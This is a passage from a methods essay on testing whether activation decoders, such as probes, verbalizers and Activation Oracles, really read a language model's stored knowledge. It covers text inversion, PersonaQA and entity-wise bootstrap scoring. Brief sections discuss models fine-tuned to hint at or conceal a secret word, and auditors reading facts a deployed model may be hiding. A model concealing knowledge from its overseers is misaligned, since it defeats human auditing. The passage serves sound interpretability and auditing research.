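The probe's accuracy is 89 per cent throughout. Adding a rule of thumb for guessing flips would raise the floor again and lower U further. Garg recommends reporting such a series and choosing the features before looking at the probe's scores.

Even with a better floor, comparing two totals can't show whether the probe and the text classifier succeed on the same items. Activations that keep only half the spelling information but add some real knowledge might score no better than the spelling alone. A third decoder, trained on the text features and the activations together, can test whether the activations add anything. In Othello, linear decoders classify squares as black, white or empty with 76.8 per cent accuracy from the placements, 74.5 per cent from the activations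 and 76.7 per cent from both, so the activations add nothing that a linear decoder can use. With the relative labels, adding the activations raises accuracy from 80.8 to 98.9 per cent. For New York City, the same test would show whether Llama-2's activations add anything to the borough names.

### Auditing a split

An audit should begin with a text-only model. The experimenter trains it on the same rows as the decoder, tunes it on the same validation set, and scores it on the same test set. Its features should include short character sequences, whole words, and the number of characters and tokens in the name. A weak text-only model makes the decoder look better than it is, so the experimenter should tune both equally thoroughly.

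On the more similar pairs of names that Gopal and colleagues built, their probe was less accurate on the pairs that the text-only string classifier got wrong. It was right on 65.3 per cent of those pairs, compared with 90.8 per cent overall.

A nearest-neighbour baseline detects cues that a general model may miss. For each test name, the experimenter finds the training name that shares the most three-letter sequences with it and copies that person's answer. Petrosyan's nearest neighbour might be Martirosyan, so the copied answer would be "Armenia". The method also finds siblings, books in a series and aliases that the split should have kept together. The experimenter can also plot the decoder's accuracy against the similarity of the nearest neighbour. If accuracy is high only for test names with a very similar name in training, the decoder is probably copying answers from similar names.

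Shuffling the attributes breaks the link between names and answers. The experimenter must shuffle them before the target network learns the facts, so the method works only for invented people or newly taught facts. If Anahit Petrosyan is as likely to come from Finland as from Armenia, the accuracy of the rule about endings falls from 87 to 33 per cent. A decoder that reads the network's knowledge should lose little accuracy, as long as the network learned the shuffled facts equally well. The control task described earlier shuffles only the decoder's labels, after the network has learned the facts, so it detects leaks in the split but not cues in the names.

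When a network has already learned real facts, the nearest equivalent is to train the same decoder on activations from a network that hasn't learned them. A random network will do if nothing better is available, but AutoPrompt's behaviour suggests that a decoder may exploit cues only when the network is trained.

The last step is to filter out the guessable items or, better, to report them separately. Filtering leaves a biased set, because it keeps only the items that the text-only model got wrong. That model scores zero on them by construction, so even a decoder that guesses at random will beat it. The experimenter should instead compare the decoder on these items with chance, or with a second text-only model that wasn't used for the filtering. Filtering can also leave very few items, like the four people in the example about surnames.

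An alternative is to write test items whose surface cues suggest the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the relevant property 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for two text-only classifiers. The text-only score shows that the wording was less misleading than the designers intended.

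Searching the text for the answer cannot replace any of these steps. In *IRC-Bench*, the search for names flagged 0.10 per cent of the passages, while a language model applying a broader standard flagged 6.8 per cent of a sample. The search could look only for the main name of nearly half of the entities, because the benchmark lists alternative names for 51.2 per cent.

Questions can also be guessable when no text leaks. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) wrote 600 questions about 50 invented users. A language model with no access to the users' histories answered 6.5 per cent of them correctly. It got 3.3 per cent right when the histories mention the fact and 9.7 per cent right when they don't, in which case the correct answer is "no". A search for names would not have found those questions. Neither benchmark tests activation decoders, so the percentages don't carry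 over to them, but a decoder's test questions can have both faults.

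## When the decoder is itself a language model

An entity split keeps the test people out of the verbalizer's question-and-answer training, but it can't remove what the verbalizer learned about them in pretraining. If a test question is about a real footballer, the verbalizer can recover his name from the activations and answer from its own memory.

### Text inversion, step by step

Suppose an auditor runs the target network on "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and asks a verbalizer which country he comes from. Text inversion would produce an answer as follows:

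1. The target network turns the sentence into activations. Whatever else these contain, they still identify the words, which the network needs in order to continue the text.
2. The verbalizer's early layers turn the activations into something close to its own representation of "Mohammad Aziz". It doesn't have to write the name out.
3. The verbalizer's later layers process the question as if the auditor had typed the name into it. The output is "Pakistan", because the verbalizer associates the name with that country.

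The target network's knowledge of Aziz plays no part in any of these steps.

The usual training data reward text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues trained their verbalizer on a million examples, and in about 600,000 of them it had to predict words next to the ones that produced the activations. For yes-or-no questions about a text, they mostly gave it single vectors, because a verbalizer that receives a whole sequence can answer many of these questions by text inversion.

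*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses separate models for the two steps. An inverter reconstructs the text from the activation at the text's last token, without receiving any question, and a second model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. The system can convey the target network's stored knowledge only if the reconstruction contains some of it. For tests of stored knowledge, it is more useful as a baseline that measures how well a decoder can answer questions through inversion alone.

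### Answering without activations

Li and colleagues first asked whether the existing benchmarks could be solved without activations. They used six kinds of fact from Hernandez and colleagues' collection. In one example, the target network's input is "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", and the verbalizer has to name the country the food comes from. The target network was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the verbalizer was a copy they had fine-tuned with Pan and colleagues' method.

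They compared this trained verbalizer with the same language model given the text and the question but no activations. They also trained an inverter on 8.8 million web passages, used it to reconstruct each text from the activations at layer 15, and gave the language model that reconstruction instead. An answer counted as correct if the right value appeared in its first 20 tokens. The percentages of correct answers were:

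| Question | Trained verbalizer | Original text, no activations | Reconstructed text, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| Athlete's position | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete's sport | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Company behind a product | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Constellation of a star | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 |

With Ministral-8B, a model from another family, the text-only version did better than the verbalizer, by 68 to 61 per cent.

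The verbalizer did better than the untrained model on the two questions about athletes, but this is weak evidence that it read anything from the target network. Fine-tuning had taught the verbalizer to answer briefly, while the untrained model sometimes used up its 20 tokens before reaching the answer.

Equal scores don't prove that the verbalizer inverted the text, either. The verbalizer and the target network began as the same model and encode the same facts, so the verbalizer would usually give the same answer whether it read those facts from the target or from its own weights. The result shows that the benchmark can't distinguish between these possibilities.

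Inversion is much harder from a single vector. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between reconstructed and original texts with BLEU, which is scored out of 100. The score was 95 when the inverter received the activations at every token and at most 13 when it received only the last one. Reconstructions from one vector tended to keep the form of a sentence but get the names wrong, as when "is the sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow" became "is the sister of Michael Swan and Joe Swan". A language model that answered from the better set of these reconstructions still averaged only about 30 per cent on the six questions.

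Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent accuracy from a single vector. It inserts the vector into each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn, and Li and colleagues counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. With one source layer and one insertion point, it averaged about 10 per cent. The higher score is also unstable, since it rose from 38 to 49 per cent when they ran the same computations one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors.

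### PersonaQA and its shuffled and invented versions

To give the two networks different knowledge, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a set of fictional people with the six attributes from the running example. The main version has 72 people. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person, about 36,000 texts in all. The target network trained on these texts, but the verbalizer did not.

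The original version pairs names with attributes that suit them, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan. PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names and redistributes the attributes. PersonaQA-Fantasy invents everything, including people such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball. The percentages of correct answers about country were:

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
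|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 17 | 72 |
| Shuffled | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Ministral, the trained verbalizer scored 100 per cent on the original version and 1 per cent on the shuffled one. A reader who saw only the first figure would conclude that the verbalizer read the target network perfectly.

When the target network had been taught shuffled facts, the trained verbalizer gave the answers one would guess from the names, not the ones the network had been taught. Li and colleagues marked the same answers against the original attributes, which this network had not been taught, and 94 per cent of the countries matched. The verbalizer's low score on the shuffled facts therefore can't be explained just by the network failing to learn them. On the network that had learned the original attributes, the verbalizer scored only 72 per cent on countries, so it gained no advantage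 from the network having learned them.

When completing sentences about its people, the fantasy target network recalled 86 per cent of the countries, 92 per cent of the music genres and between 50 and 68 per cent of the other attributes. The verbalizers' scores of zero therefore don't come from a lack of facts to read, but they might still come from the difficulty of spelling out a word like "Veloria".

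Patchscopes did seem to retain some ability on the shuffled version, scoring 24 per cent on sport and 27 per cent on board games. Li and colleagues tested whether the any-layer rule could account for this. They asked a language model each question 32 times without activations, and counted the question as correct if any of the 32 answers was right. The model scored 19 per cent on both attributes. The number of well-known sports is small, so 32 attempts will often include the right one.

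They also paired target networks and verbalizers that had or hadn't learned the shuffled facts, using a different prompt and reading the first ten layers. With an untaught verbalizer, accuracy averaged 1 to 3 per cent when the target network was untaught and 2 to 3 per cent when it had learned the facts. When the verbalizer had learned them too, accuracy rose to between 19 and 35 per cent. Teaching the target network alone made no visible difference, but it may not yet have retrieved the attributes in these early layers.

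### Forty held-out people

Li and colleagues then built a larger fantasy population of 200 people, with at most ten values per attribute. The 24 and 27 per cent averages reported earlier come from this population, and how we should interpret them depends partly on the split. The target network learned about all 200 people. The verbalizer's base model read biographies of only 160 of them before fine-tuning, and linear probes trained on the same 160. All three methods were then tested on the other 40, so the split is entity-disjoint for both the biographies the verbalizer read and the labels the probes trained on.

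The last two columns of the table come from the further test, in which the activations came from a target network that had learned about none of these people. All figures are percentages:

| Attribute | Recalled by target network | Linear probe | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer, untaught target | Patchscopes, untaught target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 24 |
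| Food | 91 | 38 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 38 |
| Drink | 78 | 30 | 33 | 33 | 28 | 34 |
| Music genre | 79 | 20 | 23 | 47 | 23 | 42 |
| Sport | 97 | 25 | 15 | 34 | 26 | 35 |
| Board game | 79 | 20 | 28 | 43 | 28 | 50 |
| Average | 74 | 25 | 24 | 35 | 27 | 37 |

If an attribute has ten equally common values, guessing gets 4 of the 40 people right on average, or 10 per cent, and gets 8 or more right about 4 per cent of the time. Most of the probe's and the trained verbalizer's scores are at least 8 out of 40, and both averages are far above 10 per cent.

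But 10 per cent is the wrong comparison if some attributes have fewer than ten values or some values are much more common than others. If a quarter of the people shared a favourite food, a decoder that always named it would score 25 per cent, about the average of both methods. Li and colleagues compare the three methods with each other, but a column showing the score from always guessing the most common training value would have been more informative.

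Li and colleagues take the 27 per cent from the untaught network as a sign that the verbalizer was drawing on its own knowledge of the people. That inference holds only if the test used people from the 160 whose biographies the verbalizer was trained on. If the test used the same 40 as before, neither network had learned about them, and the verbalizer got 27 per cent by guessing among values it had learned.

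The any-layer rule makes the Patchscopes scores even harder to compare with 10 per cent. If the 32 outputs were independent guesses among ten values, at least one would be right 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³²). But the real outputs repeat themselves and often name no valid value. When the guesses are unrelated to the truth and the ten values are equally common, the expected score is the number of different values named, divided by ten. Such guesses could score 35 per cent with only three or four different values among the 32 outputs. An experimenter can measure this chance score directly by marking each person's outputs against other people's attributes.

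The source of the probe's 25 per cent score is uncertain too. Li and colleagues think it more likely that the knowledge came from the activations than from the probe. That is reasonable given the held-out people and the arbitrary attributes, but a preference for common values would produce the same score. The score is also a poor estimate of how much the activations contain, because the probe had only 160 training people for 4,096 dimensions, strong penalties on its weights and only five iterations of fitting. The country row is weak evidence about any of the methods, because the target network itself recalled only 20 per cent of the countries.

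### Activation Oracles

Karvonen and colleagues answered the first version of this criticism in December 2025. They built their own shuffled PersonaQA because the original data weren't public. It had 100 people, with 500 biographies and interviews for each. They trained copies of three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, on these facts. Then they ran each copy on "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked their verbalizer, called an Activation Oracle, open-ended questions such as what the person's favourite food is.

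An untrained model given the activations was right about 5 per cent of the time, and an oracle with the full training was right about 14 per cent of the time. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model, reached 35 per cent.

This design meets the independence condition, which requires that neither the input text nor anything used to build the decoder carries information about the answers. The input contains only a name, and shuffling removed the connection between names and attributes. Each oracle comes from the original model, which had never been trained on the biographies. According to the abstract by Karvonen and colleagues, the oracles also never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. An oracle that recovers a name by text inversion therefore has no stored biography to look up. Shuffling keeps the number of people with each attribute value fixed, but those totals can't help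 an oracle that never trained on any of the 100 people.

The condition guarantees only that an oracle can't beat chance without the target network, so we still need to know the chance score. Karvonen and colleagues mention that often only three to five people share a value. If that held for all values, always guessing the same one would score 3 to 5 per cent, and 14 per cent would be well above chance. If a few values, such as "soccer" or "pizza", were much more common, an oracle that had learned to give short, typical answers could score several points higher than an untrained model without using the activations. The best check would be to run the same oracle on the original model's activations for the same names. Any advantage on the taught copy would then have to come from what the copy had learned.

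Karvonen and colleagues argue against treating 14 per cent as a failure, partly because nobody knows the highest score a decoder could reach. They had too few people per value to train a linear probe for comparison, and they point out that Li and colleagues' probe got only 25 per cent on related data. Given how that probe was fitted, its score is a weak guide to the highest score possible.

The target networks' knowledge was also brittle. The networks answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but scored close to chance when the same facts were put as yes-or-no questions. The vectors at a name may therefore not contain the facts in a usable form. If we accept the 80 per cent figure, the open-model oracles recovered at most about a sixth of the facts the networks could supply.

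The 35 per cent for Claude is harder to explain. Every version of the training gave about the same result, including those with the additional data that helped on the open models. The Claude oracle was also built differently. Training adjusted all of its weights instead of a small added set, the oracle replaced activations in the verbalizer instead of adding to them, and it read only one middle layer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these differences or the way Claude absorbed the biographies might be responsible. The comparison with the open models therefore can't show that larger or better models are easier to read.

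### Later tests of verbalizers

In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen, described text inversion as one of the main obstacles to evaluating these decoders. They made four changes to the training, including using text written by the target network, a better set of questions and activations from more layers. They reported that capability improved only marginally, although the oracles became more pleasant to use. They also released AObench, which they call the first comprehensive set of tests for such oracles.

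The ICML abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* gives two principles for writing training questions. A question should be solvable, meaning that the activations contain the answer, and targeted, meaning that text inversion doesn't reveal it. The same principles apply to test questions. "What is this person's name?" is solvable but not targeted. No decoder can succeed on a question about a fact that the network never learned, even though such a question is targeted. The abstract also reports that reading several layers at once lowered the training loss but didn't improve test results much, so a falling loss is not good evidence that a verbalizer has become better at reading knowledge.

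Natural language autoencoders provide more encouraging evidence. A verbalizer describes an activation in a short paragraph, and a second model is trained alongside it to rebuild the activation from that paragraph. This training rewards the verbalizer for keeping information that the activation contains.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied four released verbalizers of this kind to networks the verbalizers hadn't been trained on. For each of four base models, they fine-tuned three copies, each to hint at a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They then ran the copies on prompts that contain none of these words and used the base model's verbalizer unchanged.

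The three copies received the same prompt text. Across those positions, the descriptions included the copy's own secret word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. Text inversion would have produced the same descriptions for all three copies. The verbalizer was also the same, so its own knowledge can't explain the difference, and something in the activations must have carried the word.

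This is strong evidence that a verbalizer can read what fine-tuning added to a network, but the task is easier than PersonaQA. Each copy has one secret word, which affects everything it writes, so nearly any activation could contain a trace of it. A network that has learned 1,200 facts about 200 people has to retrieve the right fact when it reads a name. The experiment doesn't test whether a verbalizer can read a fact that belongs to one entity among many.

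*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries another way around inversion. It combines the activations of words in an analogy, such as "man", "woman" and "king", into a single vector and checks whether the description names the missing word, "queen". In cases where descriptions of the third word's vector alone never named the missing word, 77 to 82 per cent of descriptions of the combined vector did, so the answer doesn't come from that word alone. But the verbalizer is a language model that knows many analogies, and it might recover several of the words and complete the analogy itself. The test therefore doesn't separate the target network's knowledge from the verbalizer's.

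*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles that differ only in whether their training activations came from the original Qwen3-8B or from a copy fine-tuned to conceal a word. Its subtitle refers to "concept-specific blind spots" in fine-tuned oracles. If training on a network that hides something can teach an oracle to miss it, an auditor has a further reason, besides the independence condition, to train the oracle on the original model.

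### Two networks taught opposite facts

The three "moon", "ship" and "snow" copies suggest a stronger test for facts about entities, in which the experimenter teaches two networks different facts about the same names and applies one fixed decoder to both. Li and colleagues suggested a similar test at the end of their paper, which would collect questions that the target network and the verbalizer answer differently, then check whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. Using two target networks adds a direct comparison, because the text, the question and the decoder stay the same while the taught fact changes.

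For each person and attribute, the experimenter draws two different values, such as France and Japan for Mohammad Aziz's country. A coin toss determines which value network A learns, and network B learns the other. Both networks start from the same model and train on biographies that are identical except for these values. The experimenter then keeps only the facts for which each network can complete its own version.

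The decoder comes from the original model, which was trained on neither set of biographies. The experimenter fixes the layer, the question wording and every other setting in advance, or chooses them using a separate group of names. The wording has to stay fixed because a verbalizer also responds to hints in the question. When Li and colleagues added the words "The official currency must be the Shekel" to a question about a text on a New Zealand coin, their trained verbalizer answered that the currency was the shekel.

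Finally, the decoder reads both networks' activations for "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and answers the same question about each. With 200 names and one attribute, the results might be:

| Answer when reading A | Answer when reading B | Names |
|---|---|---|
| A's value | B's value | 30 |
| A's value | A's value | 45 |
| B's value | B's value | 43 |
| B's value | A's value | 2 |
| Neither | Neither | 80 |

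The decoder follows the network for the 30 names in the top row. By the usual measure, it gets 148 of 400 answers right (37 per cent), but 92 of its answers (23 per cent) are the value that the other network learned. The 14-point difference comes entirely from those 30 names and the 2 where the decoder does the reverse. The 88 names with the same answer both times each add one right answer and one wrong answer, so they cancel out.

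Text inversion would show up in these 88. A decoder that answers from the name, its own memory or a preference for common values gives the same answer whichever network it reads, so it may look accurate on one network but can't match both.

Fine-tuning alters activations in many ways, so the decoder's answers might also change between A and B for reasons unrelated to the facts. If so, the coin tosses make following and reversing equally likely. A split of 30 to 2 would then be like getting 30 heads in 32 tosses, which has a probability of less than one in a million.

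The coin toss also lets the test include plausible facts. Suppose the two values for Aziz are Pakistan and France. The name makes Pakistan the likelier guess, so name and answer are not independent in the ordinary sense. But the decoder has to tell which network learned "Pakistan", and the name doesn't help with that. The experimenter can therefore use realistic names and familiar values instead of inventing words that a verbalizer might struggle to spell.

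The tosses must be separate for each fact. If network A learned "Pakistan" for everyone and network B learned "France" for everyone, a decoder could succeed by detecting a general trace of one country, as it could with the secret words. With separate tosses, identifying the network doesn't reveal any one person's country. Separate tosses also keep the test valid if the experimenter trains the decoder on activations from A and B, as long as that training excludes the people used in the test.

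Li and colleagues' original and shuffled populations come close to this design. They used the same names and the same trained verbalizer with two networks, and marked each network's answers against both sets of attributes. For country, the results were:

| Network read | Matches its own facts | Matches the other network's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the original attributes | 72% | 3% |
| Taught the shuffled attributes | 3% | 94% |

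The verbalizer can have followed both networks in at most about 3 per cent of cases. On average, its answers matched the facts of the network it was reading 37.5 per cent of the time and those of the other network 48.5 per cent of the time. This happened because, for some reason, its guesses from names succeeded more often when it was reading the shuffled network, and all the guessable facts belonged to the other network, so these guesses counted against it. It was not reading the networks backwards. Assigning each fact by coin toss would have divided the guessable facts between the two networks and removed the imbalance.

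Running the decoder on the activations of a third, untaught network takes little extra work and shows the decoder's default answer for each name. If the decoder answers "Pakistan" for Aziz with the untaught network and with both taught ones, it is probably relying on the name. If it answers "Pakistan" by default and "France" only for the network that learned "France", the activations have overridden the default.

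The design requires training two networks, so an auditor can't apply it directly to a deployed model and the facts that model may be hiding. The result applies to facts that fine-tuning added, which a network may store differently from facts that appeared many times in pretraining. Li and colleagues suggest also using events that took place after the verbalizer's training data end, which only the target network knows about. Those facts arise naturally rather than by coin toss, so the experimenter has to measure separately how well the verbalizer could have guessed them.

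## Scoring the test and reading the pattern of results

For any split, the score is usually the percentage of test rows the decoder answers correctly. That percentage is less precise than it would be if the rows were independent, because answers about the same person tend to be right or wrong together.

### Counting entities instead of rows

Suppose a test has 600 rows, with 15 rows for each of 40 people, and the decoder gets 25 per cent of them right. If the rows were independent, the standard error would be √(0.25 × 0.75 / 600), or 1.8 percentage points. But rows about the same person tend to be right or wrong together. The decoder will probably get most of Mohammad Aziz's rows right if the vector at his name carries his attributes clearly, and it will get most of Maria Silva's wrong if the target network learned little about her.

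The correlation within an entity, ρ, measures how strongly a person's rows go together. It is 0 if the result on one row gives no information about that person's other rows, and 1 if each person's rows are either all right or all wrong. With m rows per person, the correlation multiplies the variance of the overall accuracy by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 15 rows per person and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.5, or 8. The 600 rows provide as much evidence as 600 / 8, or 75, independent rows. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 75), or 5 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 15 to 35 per cent. An experimenter who treated all 600 rows as independent would report an interval of about 21.5 to 28.5 per cent, and might wrongly conclude that the decoder beats a baseline of 18 per cent.

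Adding rows for the same people hardly helps. With 30 rows per person, the effective sample rises only from 75 to 77, and at this correlation 40 people can never provide more than 80. Doubling the number of people instead raises it to 150. If the experimenter is limited to 600 rows, three rows for each of 200 people would give an effective sample of 300.

The experimenter rarely knows the correlation in advance, and real entities have different numbers of rows. A bootstrap over entities handles both problems. The experimenter draws 40 people at random from the 40 test people, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a person is drawn, all of that person's rows are included. The experimenter calculates the accuracy on this sample, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.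 Drawing individual rows instead would ignore the correlation and give the misleading 1.8 points again.

To compare two methods, the experimenter should score both on the same people in each resample and record the difference. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) do this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* with 1,200 logic problems. They built the problems from 30 proof structures, so they resampled whole structures rather than individual problems. A probe on the smallest network separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, against 0.887 for the network's own output scores. The interval for the difference was 0.057 to 0.096.

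This bootstrap keeps the decoder fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the score varies with the people the decoder trained on. Retraining the decoder on different people does measure this.

### Choosing layers, prompts and thresholds

Suppose a decoder's true accuracy is 25 per cent at each of 32 layers, and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 scores would be about 35 per cent on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the best score would be inflated by less than this, but we can't tell from that score alone how much of it is luck. Picking the best of several prompts inflates the score in the same way.

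The experimenter should therefore make these choices on people outside the test set. Using other rows about the test people isn't enough, because a layer that happens to do well on Aziz's country will probably do well on his sport too.

*LUMOS* (2026) follows the usual practice of choosing a layer on a development set and then scoring that layer's probe on the test set. But its score is the average probability the probe gives to correct answers. A probe that gave every answer a high probability would also score well, so the experimenter needs the average for wrong answers too.

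When data are too scarce for a fixed development set, the experimenter can choose the layer inside cross-validation. Villuri and colleagues left out one proof structure at a time and chose the layer using only the remaining 29. For the smallest network, they chose layer 18 in all 30 rounds, and the score differed by at most 0.001 from the score without this precaution. Selecting the layer can't raise the score much when one layer is clearly best, but the experimenter has to keep the held-out data out of the selection to find out whether that is the case.

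The smallest network in that study, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" to all 1,200 problems, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A single threshold on the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent on structures not used to set it. A threshold carried over to other wordings of the question gave between 63 and 83 per cent, so the experimenter should also set a new threshold for each wording.

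Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, provides a protocol that separates selection from testing by entity. The study asks how a language model's answer to one yes-or-no question, such as "Is chess a sport?", shifts its answer to another about the same entity, such as "Is chess physically demanding?". It doesn't decode facts, but it involves many of the same choices. The 120 entities come equally from four domains: activities, foods, animals and social groups. The procedure is:

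1. Divide the entities at random into three folds of 40, with ten from each domain and no entity in more than one fold.
2. Divide each fold at random into a selection half and a test half of 20 entities each.
3. Use the selection half to choose the layers, the attention heads and the direction in the activations that carries the first answer.
4. Keep those choices fixed and calculate the reported results on the test half.
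5. Report the mean and standard deviation over the three folds, with intervals from a bootstrap over entities.

Each entity has 30 ordered pairs of questions, so a test half contains 600 pairs from only 20 entities. If pairs from the same entity had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample would be about 39. Repeating the study on new entities is therefore valuable, and some results varied widely between folds. For Gemma-2-9B, Armstrong measured the share of questions on which a push along the chosen direction moved the answer the opposite way. The mean over the three folds was 33 per cent, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, so a single fold could have been badly misleading. However, the folds share their questions, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the results would hold for new questions.

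A trained decoder also needs people to train on. In the five-fold cross-validation described earlier, the experimenter can choose the layer using one half of each held-out group of 40, score the decoder on the other half, and then swap the halves. But decoders from different folds share most of their training people, so their results are not independent replications.

### What to report

The report should put scores from all the splits side by side, because a difference between splits, such as the one in ScientistQA, is often more informative than any single score. It should also list, next to each score, the accuracy from always giving the most common answer and the accuracy of a text-only model trained on the same rows, which estimates the floor.

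*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows why the text-only result matters. A probe was used to pick a correct answer from four written by a language model. On 39 held-out questions with both correct and incorrect answers, it succeeded 34 times, while random choice would succeed 23 times on average. But a selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, succeeded 35 times. For most of the 39 questions, at least one answer was unreadable, and avoiding unreadable answers was often enough to find a correct one. On another 32 questions, the probe succeeded 27 times and the surface selector 24, but the interval for the difference ran from −6 to 25 percentage points.

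Another baseline is to train the same kind of probe on a different network's activations for the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses this design with three language models, each serving both as the target and as a source of activations for the others. If another network's activations work just as well, the probe's success is weak evidence of knowledge particular to the target.

The report also needs the target network's own accuracy when asked directly. That accuracy can depend on how the experimenter asks, as Villuri and colleagues found with three sizes of Qwen3:

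| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to "yes" or "no" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the scores for "yes" and "no" | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no". Someone who compared the probe only with the written answers would greatly overestimate how much the larger model was concealing. The gap between the probe and the model's output scores is much smaller.

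Finally, the experimenter should train the decoder on increasing numbers of people and plot its accuracy on the same held-out people. Suppose always giving the most common answer scores 12 per cent, and two attributes produce these curves:

| Training people | Favourite food | Board game |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 12% |
| 40 | 18% | 13% |
| 80 | 27% | 12% |
| 160 | 39% | 13% |

The curve for food is still rising at 160 people, so 39 per cent probably understates how much a decoder could read. The text-only model needs its own curve, because training on more names also makes guessing from a name easier. If that curve stays low, the rise for food comes from something in the activations beyond the spelling.

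The flat curve for board games suggests that adding a few more people to the training set won't help. If the network can't answer questions about board games, it probably never learned those facts. If it answers them correctly, the facts may be at another token or in a form that this decoder can't read.

A flat curve can also mean that 160 people are far too few, especially for a probe with thousands of weights per answer. To check this, the experimenter can insert a randomly chosen board game into the text before each name and train the same kind of decoder to read the game. If the new curve has risen by the time the decoder has 80 training people, too little training data is a less likely explanation for the flat curve. The check isn't conclusive, because a network may represent a game more clearly when it has just read it than when it has to recall it. A learning curve would also have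 shown whether Li and colleagues' linear probe needed more than its 160 training people.

### Four patterns of scores

The following percentages are invented. They describe four decoders that each answer all six questions about our 200 people. The people have realistic names, which give some clue to their attributes. The target network answers about 90 per cent of the questions correctly in every template, including the held-out one. The group holdout removes one country and omits the question about country.

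| | Random row | Template-disjoint | Combination | Entity-disjoint | Group holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Most common answer* | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| *Text-only model* | 96 | 95 | 50 | 42 | 18 |
| Remembered pairs | 97 | 94 | 21 | 19 | 14 |
| Surface cues | 96 | 93 | 51 | 43 | 17 |
| Dependence on wording | 92 | 30 | 75 | 73 | 70 |
| General decoder | 94 | 88 | 84 | 83 | 80 |

The random row split can't tell these decoders apart, since all four score above 90 per cent, as does the text-only model.

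The decoder that memorizes pairs scores 94 per cent on a new template, where the pairs were in its training data, but only 21 per cent on new combinations and 19 per cent on new people.

The decoder that relies on surface cues does much better on new people, at 43 per cent, but the text-only model scores 42 per cent. With 40 test people, a one-point difference is far too small to count. If the report left out the text-only score, the decoder might look like a partial success. When a whole country is missing from training, its names are less familiar and both scores fall close to the score from always giving the most common answer.

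The decoder that depends on wording does well on new people, new combinations and even a new country, as long as the template was in its training data. An experimenter who ran only an entity-disjoint split would miss this dependence. The network still answers correctly in the new template, so the next step is to train a second decoder on that template, as in the earlier test for locating such failures.

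The general decoder loses some accuracy on each stricter split but still scores 41 points above the text-only model on new people and 62 points above it on the held-out country. If the decoder is a verbalizer, its own knowledge could produce the same scores, so the experimenter still needs to compare them with the decoder's scores on activations from an untaught network.

Real decoders often show a mix of these patterns. If a decoder scored 60 per cent on new people, the text-only model's 42 per cent would leave 18 points unexplained. Some of the 42 points could also come from real knowledge of people whose attributes are guessable.

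### Do networks hold facts that they don't state?

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) argue that language models contain more factual knowledge than their outputs reveal. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it was missing, as it was for 64 per cent of the questions.

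One study defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scores higher. The internal score comes from a linear probe that reads the model's activations after the question and a proposed answer. The three external scores are based on the model's output probabilities. Two use the probability of producing the answer, one of them adjusted for length, and the third uses the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked.

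The probe beat the best external score for every model and every kind of fact. Its average relative advantage was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 7.2 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent.

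Remembered pairs are an unlikely explanation. Gekhman and colleagues removed every test question from the training data. For marriages, they also made sure that no person asked about in training was an answer in the test, or the other way round, so that training on one spouse couldn't reveal the other. This is close to an entity-disjoint split, although a musician could appear in training with a spouse and in the test with a record label.

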